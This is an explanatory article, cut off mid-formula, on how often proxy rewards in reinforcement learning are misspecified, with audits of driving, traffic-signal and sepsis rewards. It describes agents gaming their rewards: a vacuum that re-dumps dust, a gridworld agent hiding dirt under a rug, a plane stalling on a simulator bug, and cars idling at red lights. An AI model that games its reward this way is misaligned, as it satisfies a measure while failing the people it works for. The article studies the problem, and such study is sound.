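# How common reward misspecification is in reinforcement learning, and how often proxy rewards fail

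## What a proxy reward is, and four senses in which it can fail

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a computer program calculates after each action. Researchers have trained Go-playing programs, robot controllers and, in part, today's large language models this way. People decide what earns reward, and they usually choose a proxy for what they want. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum wants a clean floor, but the training program might measure the dust that goes into the bin. When the proxy differs from the aim, a system can collect a lot of reward while doing the job badly.

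In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found flaws in nearly every driving reward they examined and suggested that rewards for other tasks might have the same problem. Testing that suggestion requires a definition of "failure", because the word covers at least four things, each of which occurs at its own rate.

### States, policies and returns

At every step the system is in some state s (for the vacuum: where it stands, where the dust lies, what is in the bin). It takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) turns that one transition into a number. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses actions in each state, and a trajectory is one complete run of states and actions that the policy produces. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory:

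G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T)

Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over many runs. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, which the sums below leave out.) This average ranks all possible policies, and as Knox and colleagues observe, even a perfect optimiser is only as good as that ranking.

The true objective is what the designer or other affected people want from the task, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the function that the training program uses instead.

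### Why designers settle for a proxy

The true objective is often hard to measure. In their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that an agent scored on how much dirt it cleans up is bound to bring in a load each morning and quickly clean it up again. The real aim is a clean floor, but that is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give a more recent example in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, where engineers want a recommender system to serve its users' well-being but train it on clicks or watch time because they can count those.

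Other objectives are easy to detect but achieved too rarely to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily recognise a win, but a system that starts by acting at random almost never wins. If it were rewarded only for winning, it would receive zero reward run after run and have nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly reward the game score instead, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends levels. In a similar technique called reward shaping, the designer tries to speed up learning by adding rewards for behaviour thought to lead to success.

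A reward function for driving has to combine many considerations and many people's interests into one number. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear and passenger comfort. They also list the interests of pedestrians, cyclists, regulators, manufacturers and nearby residents, and note that the weight given to these interests may differ by region. They found no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches the interests of the people concerned.

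A proxy reward is not necessarily a mistake just because it differs from the true objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work on learners with limited capacity, for which the best reward to train on may differ from the true objective.

### What to count

| Failure | What it means | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking | The proxy orders some outcomes differently from the true objective | Reward functions examined |
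| Hackability | Some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one | Pairs of a proxy and a true objective, in a given environment |
| Harm | Training on the proxy leaves true performance below a baseline | Training experiments |
| Exploitation | A system earns reward by a route the designer did not intend | Runs of a system |

In this literature, "reward misspecification" usually means a wrong ranking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as a proxy's failure to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective.

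The term "reward hacking" is less settled. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses it for a fault in the objective that allows an easy solution that violates the designer's intent. Dharna and colleagues use it for an event, when an agent discovers an unintended way to obtain reward. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title term for much the same behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by its result, when the trained policy has a lower true reward than some reference policy. A published rate of "reward hacking" might therefore be a share of reward functions, runs or experiments, and comparing two such rates can be meaningless. The behavioural sense is the most convenient because it leaves "hackable" free to describe a property of the proxy.

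### A robot paid by the unit of dust

A hypothetical robot earns one point for each unit of dust it sucks up. This example adapts a later variant of Russell and Norvig's agent, cited by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the vacuum cleaner ejects its dust to collect more.

The room holds ten scattered units of dust. The robot takes six minutes to find and collect one, and a run lasts an hour. The robot can also open a flap that drops one unit from the bin onto the floor in front of it. Dropping a unit and sucking it up again takes two minutes. The true objective is a clean floor, so the true return is the number of units off the floor when the hour ends.

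A robot that sweeps the room collects all ten units in sixty minutes. A robot that uses the flap spends six minutes collecting its first unit, and can then drop and re-collect it twenty-seven times in the remaining fifty-four.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the room | 10 | 10 |
| Work the flap | 28 | 1 |

The proxy's ranking is wrong because it puts 28 above 10, while the true objective puts 1 below 10. Anyone who knows about the flap can see this by reading the reward function, without building or training a robot.

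The pair is hackable too, because switching from sweeping to working the flap gains eighteen points and leaves nine more units on the floor. If the flap is welded shut, the same reward function becomes harmless, because every unit collected stays collected and the two returns agree on every possible run. A rate of hackability therefore has to count reward functions together with their environments. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about rewarding an agent for items along a path, which seems sensible unless the items reappear after each visit.

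A proxy that ranks outcomes wrongly is not always hackable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, imagine a robot with three rooms to clean, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, it omits a room the owner cares about, but no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true objective. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

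To show harm, a researcher needs a training experiment and a baseline for comparison. Suppose that training does lead the dust robot to the flap, so that it removes one unit an hour. Training on this proxy did harm if the baseline is the household's old machine, which removed six units an hour, but it brought a slight improvement if the baseline is an untrained robot that removed none. *Correlated Proxies* uses a base policy, such as typical human driving, as its baseline. Pan and colleagues instead compared more capable agents with less capable ones trained on the same proxy. They deliberately built nine misspecified rewards and saw true reward fall in five, so even a proxy known to be wrong need not do harm in a given experiment.

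Exploitation is measured by the share of runs in which it occurs. If the trained robot works the flap in 130 of 200 runs, its exploit rate is 65%. Exploitation can be harmless. If the robot had eighty minutes instead of sixty, it could sweep the whole room first and then spend the last twenty minutes on ten rounds at the flap. The floor would be spotless, and the robot would collect twenty points, half of them without cleaning anything.

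### A learner too weak to cheat

Whether the robot ever finds the flap trick depends on how it learns. Say it starts from a factory sweeping routine and explores by random deviation. Each minute, it has a 1 in 100 chance of opening the flap and, if it does, a 1 in 100 chance of staying to suck the dust up again instead of driving on. The full trick then occurs about once in 10,000 minutes. Fifty training runs total 3,000 minutes, which gives the robot roughly a one in four chance of hitting on the trick. Most robots trained for that long would sweep the room and appear well behaved. After 5,000 runs, the trick would have occurred about thirty times, giving a competent learning algorithm plenty of chances to learn that it earns more reward.

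The reward function is equally wrong and equally hackable in both cases, and only the harm and the exploit rate differ. Krakovna and colleagues expect this in general, since a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly misspecified task, while a poorer one misses it and stays closer to the intended outcome. Pan and colleagues saw this happen in a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed. Smaller policy networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones parked it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast and left its passengers stuck. A low exploit rate among weak systems is therefore poor evidence that the reward is sound.

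Weak learners are not necessarily safe. The dust example was set up so that the honest route was the easier one to find. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated cleaning task in which the cheat is easier to find. The agent can carry dirt to a disposal bin or throw a rug over it, and the proxy counts the squares that a cheap sensor does not read as dirty. Covering dirt takes one action, while honest disposal takes a sequence (go to the dirt, pick it up, go to the bin, deposit it) that random exploration seldom completes. A standard learning algorithm trained on the proxy ended with a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24 and a true score of zero. This was one small map with a gap between proxy and true score that Osei put there deliberately, so the result shows that an agent can find the cheat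 first, but not how often that happens.

### Failures that are not the reward's fault

An easy way to repair the dust robot's reward is to add one point for each unit that enters the bin and subtract one for each unit that leaves. The total then equals the number of units in the bin at the end, which is the true return. Sweeping still earns 10 points, and working the flap now earns 28 − 27 = 1.

A robot trained on the repaired reward can still do badly. For example, it might wedge itself under the sofa after eighteen minutes with three units in the bin. That is poor optimisation, so it isn't included in any of the four counts. Amodei and colleagues make the same distinction between a designer who specified the wrong objective and one who specified the right objective for a system that then learned badly. Osei's experiment includes an example of poor learning. With a penalty for hiding dirt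 or failing to deliver it, and some demonstrations of honest cleaning to learn from, the agent stopped using the rug but delivered only two of the four patches of dirt. It would have earned more reward by delivering all four, so the shortfall came from the learning.

Goal misgeneralisation is easier to confuse with a bad reward. It occurs when a system trained on a correct reward learns some other goal that coincided with the right one during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which reaching a coin earns a reward of 10 and everything else earns nothing. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the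 training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from incompetence. In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, it kept following and accumulated negative reward. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it just got stuck, which is an example of incompetence.

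The reward that the bad behaviour receives shows whether the reward function is misspecified or the agent has generalised badly. If the dust robot works the flap, its original reward is high while the floor stays dirty, so the reward is misspecified. The CoinRun agent's reward is low when it misses the coin, so the function still scores the behaviour correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a case that looks similar to CoinRun, in which a robot meets lava after deployment, but its reward depends on a terrain recogniser built for grass and dirt paths. The recogniser's output is meaningless on lava and so is the reward, which may favour driving straight in. This is misspecification, even though nothing went wrong in training. Both faults can also occur in the same system, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), when an imperfectly specified goal then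 generalises badly.

### The simulator bug

Simulator bugs are a borderline case. Pan and colleagues trained agents to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, using a proxy that rewarded staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true objective was the game score. Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator keeps running, so the proxy reward keeps accumulating.

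One can blame the program, since fixing the bug would remove the exploit without changing the reward, or equally the reward function, since it rewarded a stationary plane in the only simulator the agents had. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether one would normally fix the reward or the environment, and they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". In one case, the hiders in a simulated game of hide-and-seek picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers changed both the environment and the reward, by fencing in the playing area and adding a penalty for leaving it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid the choice by treating the training environment as part of the task specification, so that a bug is a false assumption by the designer about how the simulated world works.

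The choice of sense affects how many failures are counted. A count of exploited runs would include every run in which the plane stalled, even though someone auditing the Riverraid reward on paper would have no reason to fault it for the bug. Some agents found the bug, but in Pan and colleagues' results this proxy is still one of the four out of nine that did no harm, because agents with larger networks typically flew better and scored more.

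## Published reward functions for driving: how many fail basic checks

Driving is a convenient task for finding reward functions that rank outcomes wrongly, because nearly everyone agrees that a car should not crash, even if they disagree about how it should trade speed against comfort. Knox and colleagues collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues, and added six from respected venues that focus on driving, for a total of 19. They then chose ten, by their own account arbitrarily, and tried to reconstruct each paper's reward function completely.

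Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, length of a time step and the conditions that end a run, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details through extensive correspondence with the authors. The ten turned out to be so alike that the researchers did not seek the same detail for the other nine papers in the survey. The counts below therefore have different denominators. The counts come from the final version of the survey, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

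### Eight checks

| Check | A reward function fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | It rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no assurance that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | It scores two drives in the opposite order to the one people agree on | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Risk tolerance | It favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 failed |
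| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained systems misbehave in a way that earns reward | One mild case, none catastrophic |
| 5. Missing attribute | It omits an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two of its terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned it until the trained system behaved acceptably | 8 of 8 who described their process |
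| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem specification | 9 of 10 failed |

Failing any of the first five checks shows that the reward function is flawed, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. An earlier version of the survey also classified missing attributes as a warning, so there were four checks of each kind.

To apply the fifth check, which is for missing attributes, Knox and colleagues assumed that their own list of what matters in driving was complete, and they called the exercise highly subjective. Almost any short reward function would fail this check. One of the ten they reviewed, for crossing an intersection, has three terms: a small penalty for each time step, a penalty for a collision and a bonus for arriving.

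The shaping count also depends on judgement, though less so. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 papers used shaping, thought two more arguably did, and found none in the remaining four. The shaping in the 13 includes rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, steering anything but straight and having the turn signal on. These terms encourage particular ways of driving that are sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

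Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, so a shaped reward is not necessarily flawed. Eight of the 13 shaped rewards were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Two acknowledged using shaping, and one mentioned a drawback.

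Designing a reward by trial and error is also a warning sign. The designer trains a system, adjusts the reward to correct behavior they dislike, and trains again. The final reward may suit the learning algorithm and length of training used in those trials but work badly with others. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences, but later experiments have found that this overfitting occurs.

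### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presumed that anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the parked car.

A reward function can easily score a crash above staying parked. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a car one point for each step of progress and takes one away for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes earns 4 − 1 = 3 points, while a parked car earns none.

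Nine of the ten closely studied reward functions allow the comparison. (In the tenth task, collisions appear to be impossible.) These are the returns that Knox and colleagues calculated, rounded:

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA's original reward | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, learner that first imitates people | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
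| Town driving, reward based on a precomputed path | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Town driving, learner that directs a motion planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10 | 0.8 |

(For the crowd task, the survey prints −515.71 as the return of the crash. That must be a slip, because only a figure near −2,342 gives the results it goes on to report.)

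Only the last two reward functions score the parked car above the crash. The first row shows how the others go wrong. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator, and its developers published this reward function with it in 2017. Each metre of progress earns one point, and total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the score by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The car that crashes also loses two points for leaving the lane and earns nothing for the second half of the route, but the 500 points it earned for the first half outweigh the penalties.

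Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher score to a car that crashes halfway through every trip than to one that stays at home. All nine rank a completed drive highest, so a system that had learned to drive perfectly would gain nothing by crashing, but the wrong ranking matters when the system cannot yet drive safely.

### How many kilometres per crash

The two reward functions that passed might still score a car that crashes far too often above one that stays parked. Knox's slides give an example with 10 points for a completed drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These values rank the three outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten and completes the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, which is more than it would get by staying parked.

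The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. The two options are equally good when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, each of which covers the whole route, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half of it. The distance driven per crash is therefore

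kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Suppose that parking earns 0, a successful drive earns 100, a crashed drive earns −50 and the route is 1 km long. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 50/150 = 1/3. The car then completes p/(1 − p) = 0.5 successful trips per crash. If crashes happen halfway along the route on average, that is one crash per kilometre. Two trips in three end in a crash at this rate, and a car that does slightly better earns more on average than a parked one.

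For the intersection reward, p is 0.83. The route is only about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash per 0.11 km, or about five successful crossings for each collision. The crowd-driving reward is the strictest of the nine, with a break-even rate of one crash per 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. The worst drivers were 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit, whose risk they estimated at 37 times that of sober drivers of the same age. Even the strictest reward function favours driving at 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate. That multiple implies roughly one crash per 2,000 km for the drunk teenagers and about one per 75,000 km for sober drivers of the same age.

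The same formula shows how large a penalty would be needed. If parking earns 0, success earns S and a crashed drive earns −C, then p/(1 − p) is simply C/S. For a break-even distance of K kilometres on a route of L kilometres,

C = S × (K/L − 0.5)

With S = 100 and a 1 km route, the reward for a drive that ends in a crash would have to be about −200,000, instead of −50, to match the drunk teenager, and about −7.5 million to match the sober one.

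Numbers this large cause practical problems. Knox's slides include a warning about clipping, in which the training software limits every reward to a fixed range. In the slides' example, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 reduces the collision penalty to one point. If parking earns 0, driving then breaks even with parking at one crash per 1.5 route lengths, instead of one per roughly a million.

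Knox and colleagues suggest that one way to choose such weights without guessing is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, already prices small changes in the risk of death, using a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. The researchers knew of no one who had trained a driving system on a financial reward.

### How far the results can be trusted

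The sample is small. Even if the nine reward functions had been drawn at random from a large population, a result of 7 out of 9 would be compatible with a true share between about 40% and 97%. They were not drawn at random, and all came from research prototypes, so the survey does not provide a failure rate for the reward functions that companies use in cars on public roads.

One of the seven failures is the racing game, where nobody is hurt in a crash. Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Without it, six of the remaining eight fail.

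The returns also depend on assumptions about speeds, route lengths and what a parked car does. Knox and colleagues expected other assumptions to leave the qualitative results unchanged, but at least one verdict depends on them. The reward for the system that directs a motion planner penalises the gap between the car's actual speed and its desired speed, which the system itself sets. The calculation assumes that the desired speed stays at 60 km/h while the car sits still for six minutes, which produces the −3,711 in the table. If the system first lowered its desired speed to nearly zero, the penalty would almost vanish, while a bonus for keeping away from other cars would continue to accumulate. By the same formula, the parked car would then earn about 2,290 points. The reward function would correctly rank staying parked above crashing, but it would wrongly rank it above completing the drive,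 which earns 550 points.

Discounting is a weaker objection. Knox and colleagues added up rewards without it, whereas nearly all the papers trained their systems with it, so the learning algorithms used different totals. But discounting mostly reduces the weight of distant crashes. In the paper whose learner first imitates people, future rewards shrink by 10% for every tenth of a second. At the start of the drive, a crash thirty seconds ahead therefore has a weight of about 0.00000000000002. Driving towards it scores about 600, while parking scores 0, and the collision penalty hardly counts until the last couple of seconds.

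The most serious objection to a realistic crash penalty is that it might prevent learning altogether. An untrained system crashes on almost every trip. If it loses millions of points each time, it correctly learns that it is not safe enough to drive, stops moving and never gets the practice it needs. *DriveMind* (2025) compared several older reward functions and found that one with large safety penalties often produced overly conservative driving. Another consisted only of a collision penalty, and a standard learning algorithm trained on it ended up at nearly zero speed. That second case is poor evidence for the objection, however, because a reward with no term for progress gives a parked car the same score as one that completes its trip without a collision.

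Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treat leniency as temporary shaping, with a collision penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the system improves. They also point out that a fixed lenient penalty stops being justified as the system improves, because a penalty just mild enough to keep a beginner moving is too mild for a better driver. This answer is good in principle, but they had not tried it and listed a demonstration as a task for future research.

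Knox and colleagues saw no trained system exploiting a blatantly catastrophic loophole in the driving literature. The one loophole they identify is in the racing game, where the reward penalised distance from the middle of the track and the cars stayed near the middle instead of taking the fastest line. They suspect that designers removed worse loopholes through trial and error, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles for points would change the reward. The survey is therefore strong evidence that reward functions rank outcomes wrongly, but only weak evidence that trained systems exploit those errors. Later papers have not always made this distinction. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), for example, cites the survey for the claim that reward hacking has appeared in autonomous driving.

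### Driving rewards since the survey

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) later reported a clear case of exploitation involving Roach, a popular system for driving in CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading, much like the path-based reward in Knox and colleagues' sample. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects reward at every step. Lights in CARLA are red for a long time and green only briefly, and some systems learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs this behavior eventually disappeared, but the finished systems still slowed down as they approached a green light.

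Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the survey, replaced the sum with one main term, the percentage of the route completed. A collision ends the run, and milder violations such as speeding reduce the reward for that moment by some fraction. This removes most of the hints about how to drive and caps the total at 100 points, so waiting at lights earns nothing.

The new system did well, scoring 64 out of 100 for driving against Roach's 22. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of the reward, because the new system also trained on 30 times as much data and could see further. A more direct comparison varied only the reward and the number of samples in each learning update. With small updates, Roach's reward scored 34 and the new one 21. With updates four times as large, the new reward scored 38 and Roach's fell to 2, because the cars got stuck collecting points for good position and heading without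 going anywhere. The two rewards' best scores were only four points apart, so the main advantage of the new, simple reward was that it kept working as training grew.

Jaeger and colleagues' reward still fails Knox and colleagues' crash-versus-parked check. A collision subtracts one point and ends the run, so a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small to avoid punishing the system early in training for starting to drive. The benchmark's driving score has the same defect, since it multiplies route completion by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, and a parked car has completed none of the route. Even so, the new system hit far fewer vehicles than Roach did (0.36 against 2.42 on the benchmark's measure). A reward function can fail the crash-versus-parked check and still produce safer driving than its competitors,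 because a crash that ends the run forfeits everything the car could have earned on the rest of the route.

Before *CaRL* appeared, Knox and colleagues had described another weakness of rewarding progress. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway averages 50% progress, and so does one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, but passengers would much rather use the second.

Reviews of the wider literature suggest that most designers have carried on as before. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the reward in most of the driving papers they examined was a sum of terms. Nine left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. Their sample shares some rewards with the earlier one, including CARLA's original reward and the intersection and crowd-driving rewards, so it is only partly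 independent confirmation. The only method they found for validating a reward function was Knox and colleagues' eight checks, which they considered impractical to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving. That objection is fair for the loophole check, which requires someone to notice bad behaviour and trace it to the reward, but less so for the crash-versus-parked comparison, which takes a few lines of arithmetic.

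*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes weighted sums as typical and warns that too many terms can obscure the main objective. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, covered around 100 papers that use CARLA and still listed sparse rewards among the field's persistent challenges. Sparse rewards can lead designers to add shaping. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, rewards progress and speed, penalises deviation from the lane centre, and adds a final bonus for success or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Its lane-centre penalty is the same kind of shaping that the 2021 survey criticised.

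The way researchers write rewards has changed more than the rewards themselves. *LearningFlow* (2025) still describes manual design as the most common approach, but researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a code-writing agent produces a shaped reward function, and the researchers judge it by how often the trained car completes its task. This success rate is an explicit measure of the design, which trial and error often lacks, but it is crude because a car that crashes and a car that never moves both count as failures.

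*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the terms of the reward from a person's stated objectives, removes terms that overlap, and then has the person choose between outcomes to narrow down the weights. The last step builds something like the preference check into the design, so that the finished weights agree with the person's answers. This step can only help with comparisons that someone thinks to ask about.

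### What the authors conjectured about other tasks

Knox and colleagues cautiously suggested that the near-universal flaws they found in driving reward functions "might also exist pervasively across reward design for other tasks". They also wrote that such flaws "anecdotally" appear common throughout reinforcement learning. They had not examined reward functions from other tasks, and they recommended applying the checks more widely as future work.

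They were somewhat bolder about trial-and-error design. After informal conversations with many researchers, they suspected that it was widespread in many other domains, and extrapolated that it was the dominant way of designing rewards for reinforcement learning in general. This claim is about how people design rewards, and a designer who uses trial and error may still arrive at a sound one.

Driving could also be an unusually hard case, since its reward has to balance many interests and most of the value of a trip comes at the end. Knox and colleagues expected such difficulties to apply widely, particularly to tasks in the physical world. These difficulties apply much less to a game such as Go, where a program can earn one point for winning and none for losing, so its average return is its probability of winning.

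## Reward functions in other applications

Nobody appears to have repeated Knox and colleagues' audit in another field, so there is no failure rate to compare with the seven out of nine found in driving. This is the largest gap in the evidence for their conjecture. Large reviews of other fields do not check reward functions one at a time. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) reviewed 246 articles on reinforcement learning in healthcare but did not formally assess their quality, because the field has no established reporting standards.

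The nearest thing to a count comes from research on traffic lights. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviewed the rewards in 44 studies and found only two that considered pedestrians or other forms of transport as well as vehicles. Eleven used only queue length. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) reports two out of 45, but its review is nearly the same, so it is not independent confirmation. This check resembles the missing-attribute check for driving and is just as easy for a reward to fail. It also doesn't show how many of the 44 rewards rank outcomes in the wrong order.

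The rest of the evidence comes from studies that compare an application's usual rewards with outcomes that matter more, or with each other. Experiments like those of Pan and colleagues in simulated traffic, epidemics and glucose control cannot show how common misspecification is, because the researchers chose wrong rewards on purpose.

### Traffic lights

A trained traffic signal controller chooses which lights at a junction turn green and for how long. Its main purpose is to shorten journeys, but as *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) notes, travel time is hard to use as a reward. Nobody knows a car's travel time until the car arrives, and by then the controller has made many more decisions.

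Researchers often penalise queue length instead of travel time, and it is a good proxy. A car that waits for thirty seconds adds one to the queue in each of those seconds, so adding up the queue length at every second of a run gives the cars' total waiting time. As long as cars either stand still or drive at a steady speed, the controller that minimises this total also minimises travel time. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) gives a proof of this. It also warns that rewards combining queue length and waiting time give very different results depending on the weights, even though both quantities are correlated with travel time.

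Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, tested twelve rewards on a simulated copy of a junction in Greater Manchester. They trained ten controllers on each reward, kept the best one, and measured how long vehicles stood still in 100 scenarios at each of three levels of traffic. These are the average waits in seconds for some of the rewards and for two controllers that do not learn:

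| Controller | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for average speed | 6.2 | 15.0 |
| Penalised for queue length | 6.6 | 16.2 |
| Rewarded for reducing the queue | 6.5 | 18.9 |
| Penalised for waiting time | 6.6 | 26.3 |
| Rewarded for reducing waiting time | 7.2 | 29.2 |
| Rewarded for each vehicle that gets through | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| No learning: longest queue goes first | 6.3 | 21.3 |
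| No learning: common British system | 8.7 | 27.9 |

In heavy traffic, four of the twelve rewards produced controllers that did worse than the simple rule of serving the longest queue.

Counting the vehicles that get through was by far the worst reward, even though it sounds sensible. It probably did badly because good and bad controllers get nearly the same number through. In light traffic, 857 vehicles arrive in half an hour. If each waits 28 seconds, about 13 are standing at the junction at any moment, compared with 3 if each waits 6 seconds. The controller with the longer waits therefore gets only about ten fewer vehicles through by the end, or roughly 1%.

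The result for waiting time is more surprising, because the study also judged controllers by waiting time. In heavy traffic, vehicles waited three-quarters longer under the controller trained on waiting time than under the one trained on speed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that waiting time is harder to learn from because it depends on earlier moments, and that rewarding speed also discourages queues that creep forward without stopping. Ranking controllers by the waiting-time reward without discounting would give the same order as the study's ranking, so the poor result must come from how the controller learned. That includes its discount factor of 0.8, which gives an event ten decisions ahead about a tenth of its full weight.

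Rewards for reducing a queue show even more clearly that a poor outcome need not mean a wrong reward. Let q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on be the queue length at successive decisions, and let γ be the discount factor. Over a long run the return is

(q₀ − q₁) + γ(q₁ − q₂) + γ²(q₂ − q₃) + … = q₀ − (1 − γ)(q₁ + γq₂ + γ²q₃ + …)

The controller cannot change the starting queue q₀, and the rest is the discounted queue length multiplied by a constant. The two queue rewards therefore rank all controllers identically, but the controllers trained on them differed by nearly three seconds in heavy traffic. Similar rewards for reducing delay, which seven earlier studies had favoured, were among the worst in this comparison.

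Such results also vary between studies. *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2022) found that queue length worked better than "pressure", which compares the traffic on the roads into and out of a junction. Work on two earlier systems had found the opposite.

Queue length is a good proxy for drivers' delay, but cities want traffic lights to do more than reduce delay. The Manchester simulation left out pedestrians and the phase of the lights that serves them. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that other rewards cut nominal travel time but let fewer vehicles through, raised emissions or made the controller unstable. It tested only one simple junction, and its own reward came out best. Designers sometimes cannot include such outcomes in the reward. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark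 that scores controllers partly on emissions, near-collisions and fairness between approaches, notes that the simulator CityFlow has no model of emissions. A controller trained in CityFlow can therefore reduce emissions only indirectly, by optimizing something else.

### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and keep adjusting the doses. Researchers have trained many policies on old hospital records to recommend these doses. The true objective is for patients to survive and recover well.

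The simplest reward is positive if the patient lives and negative if the patient dies. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such rewards as less prone to misspecification, but they give the learner only one signal per patient. Many researchers therefore add rewards for intermediate progress, using two measurements. The SOFA score rises as organs fail, and the level of lactate in the blood rises when cells are short of oxygen. A common formula for the reward at each step is

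r = −0.025 × U − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

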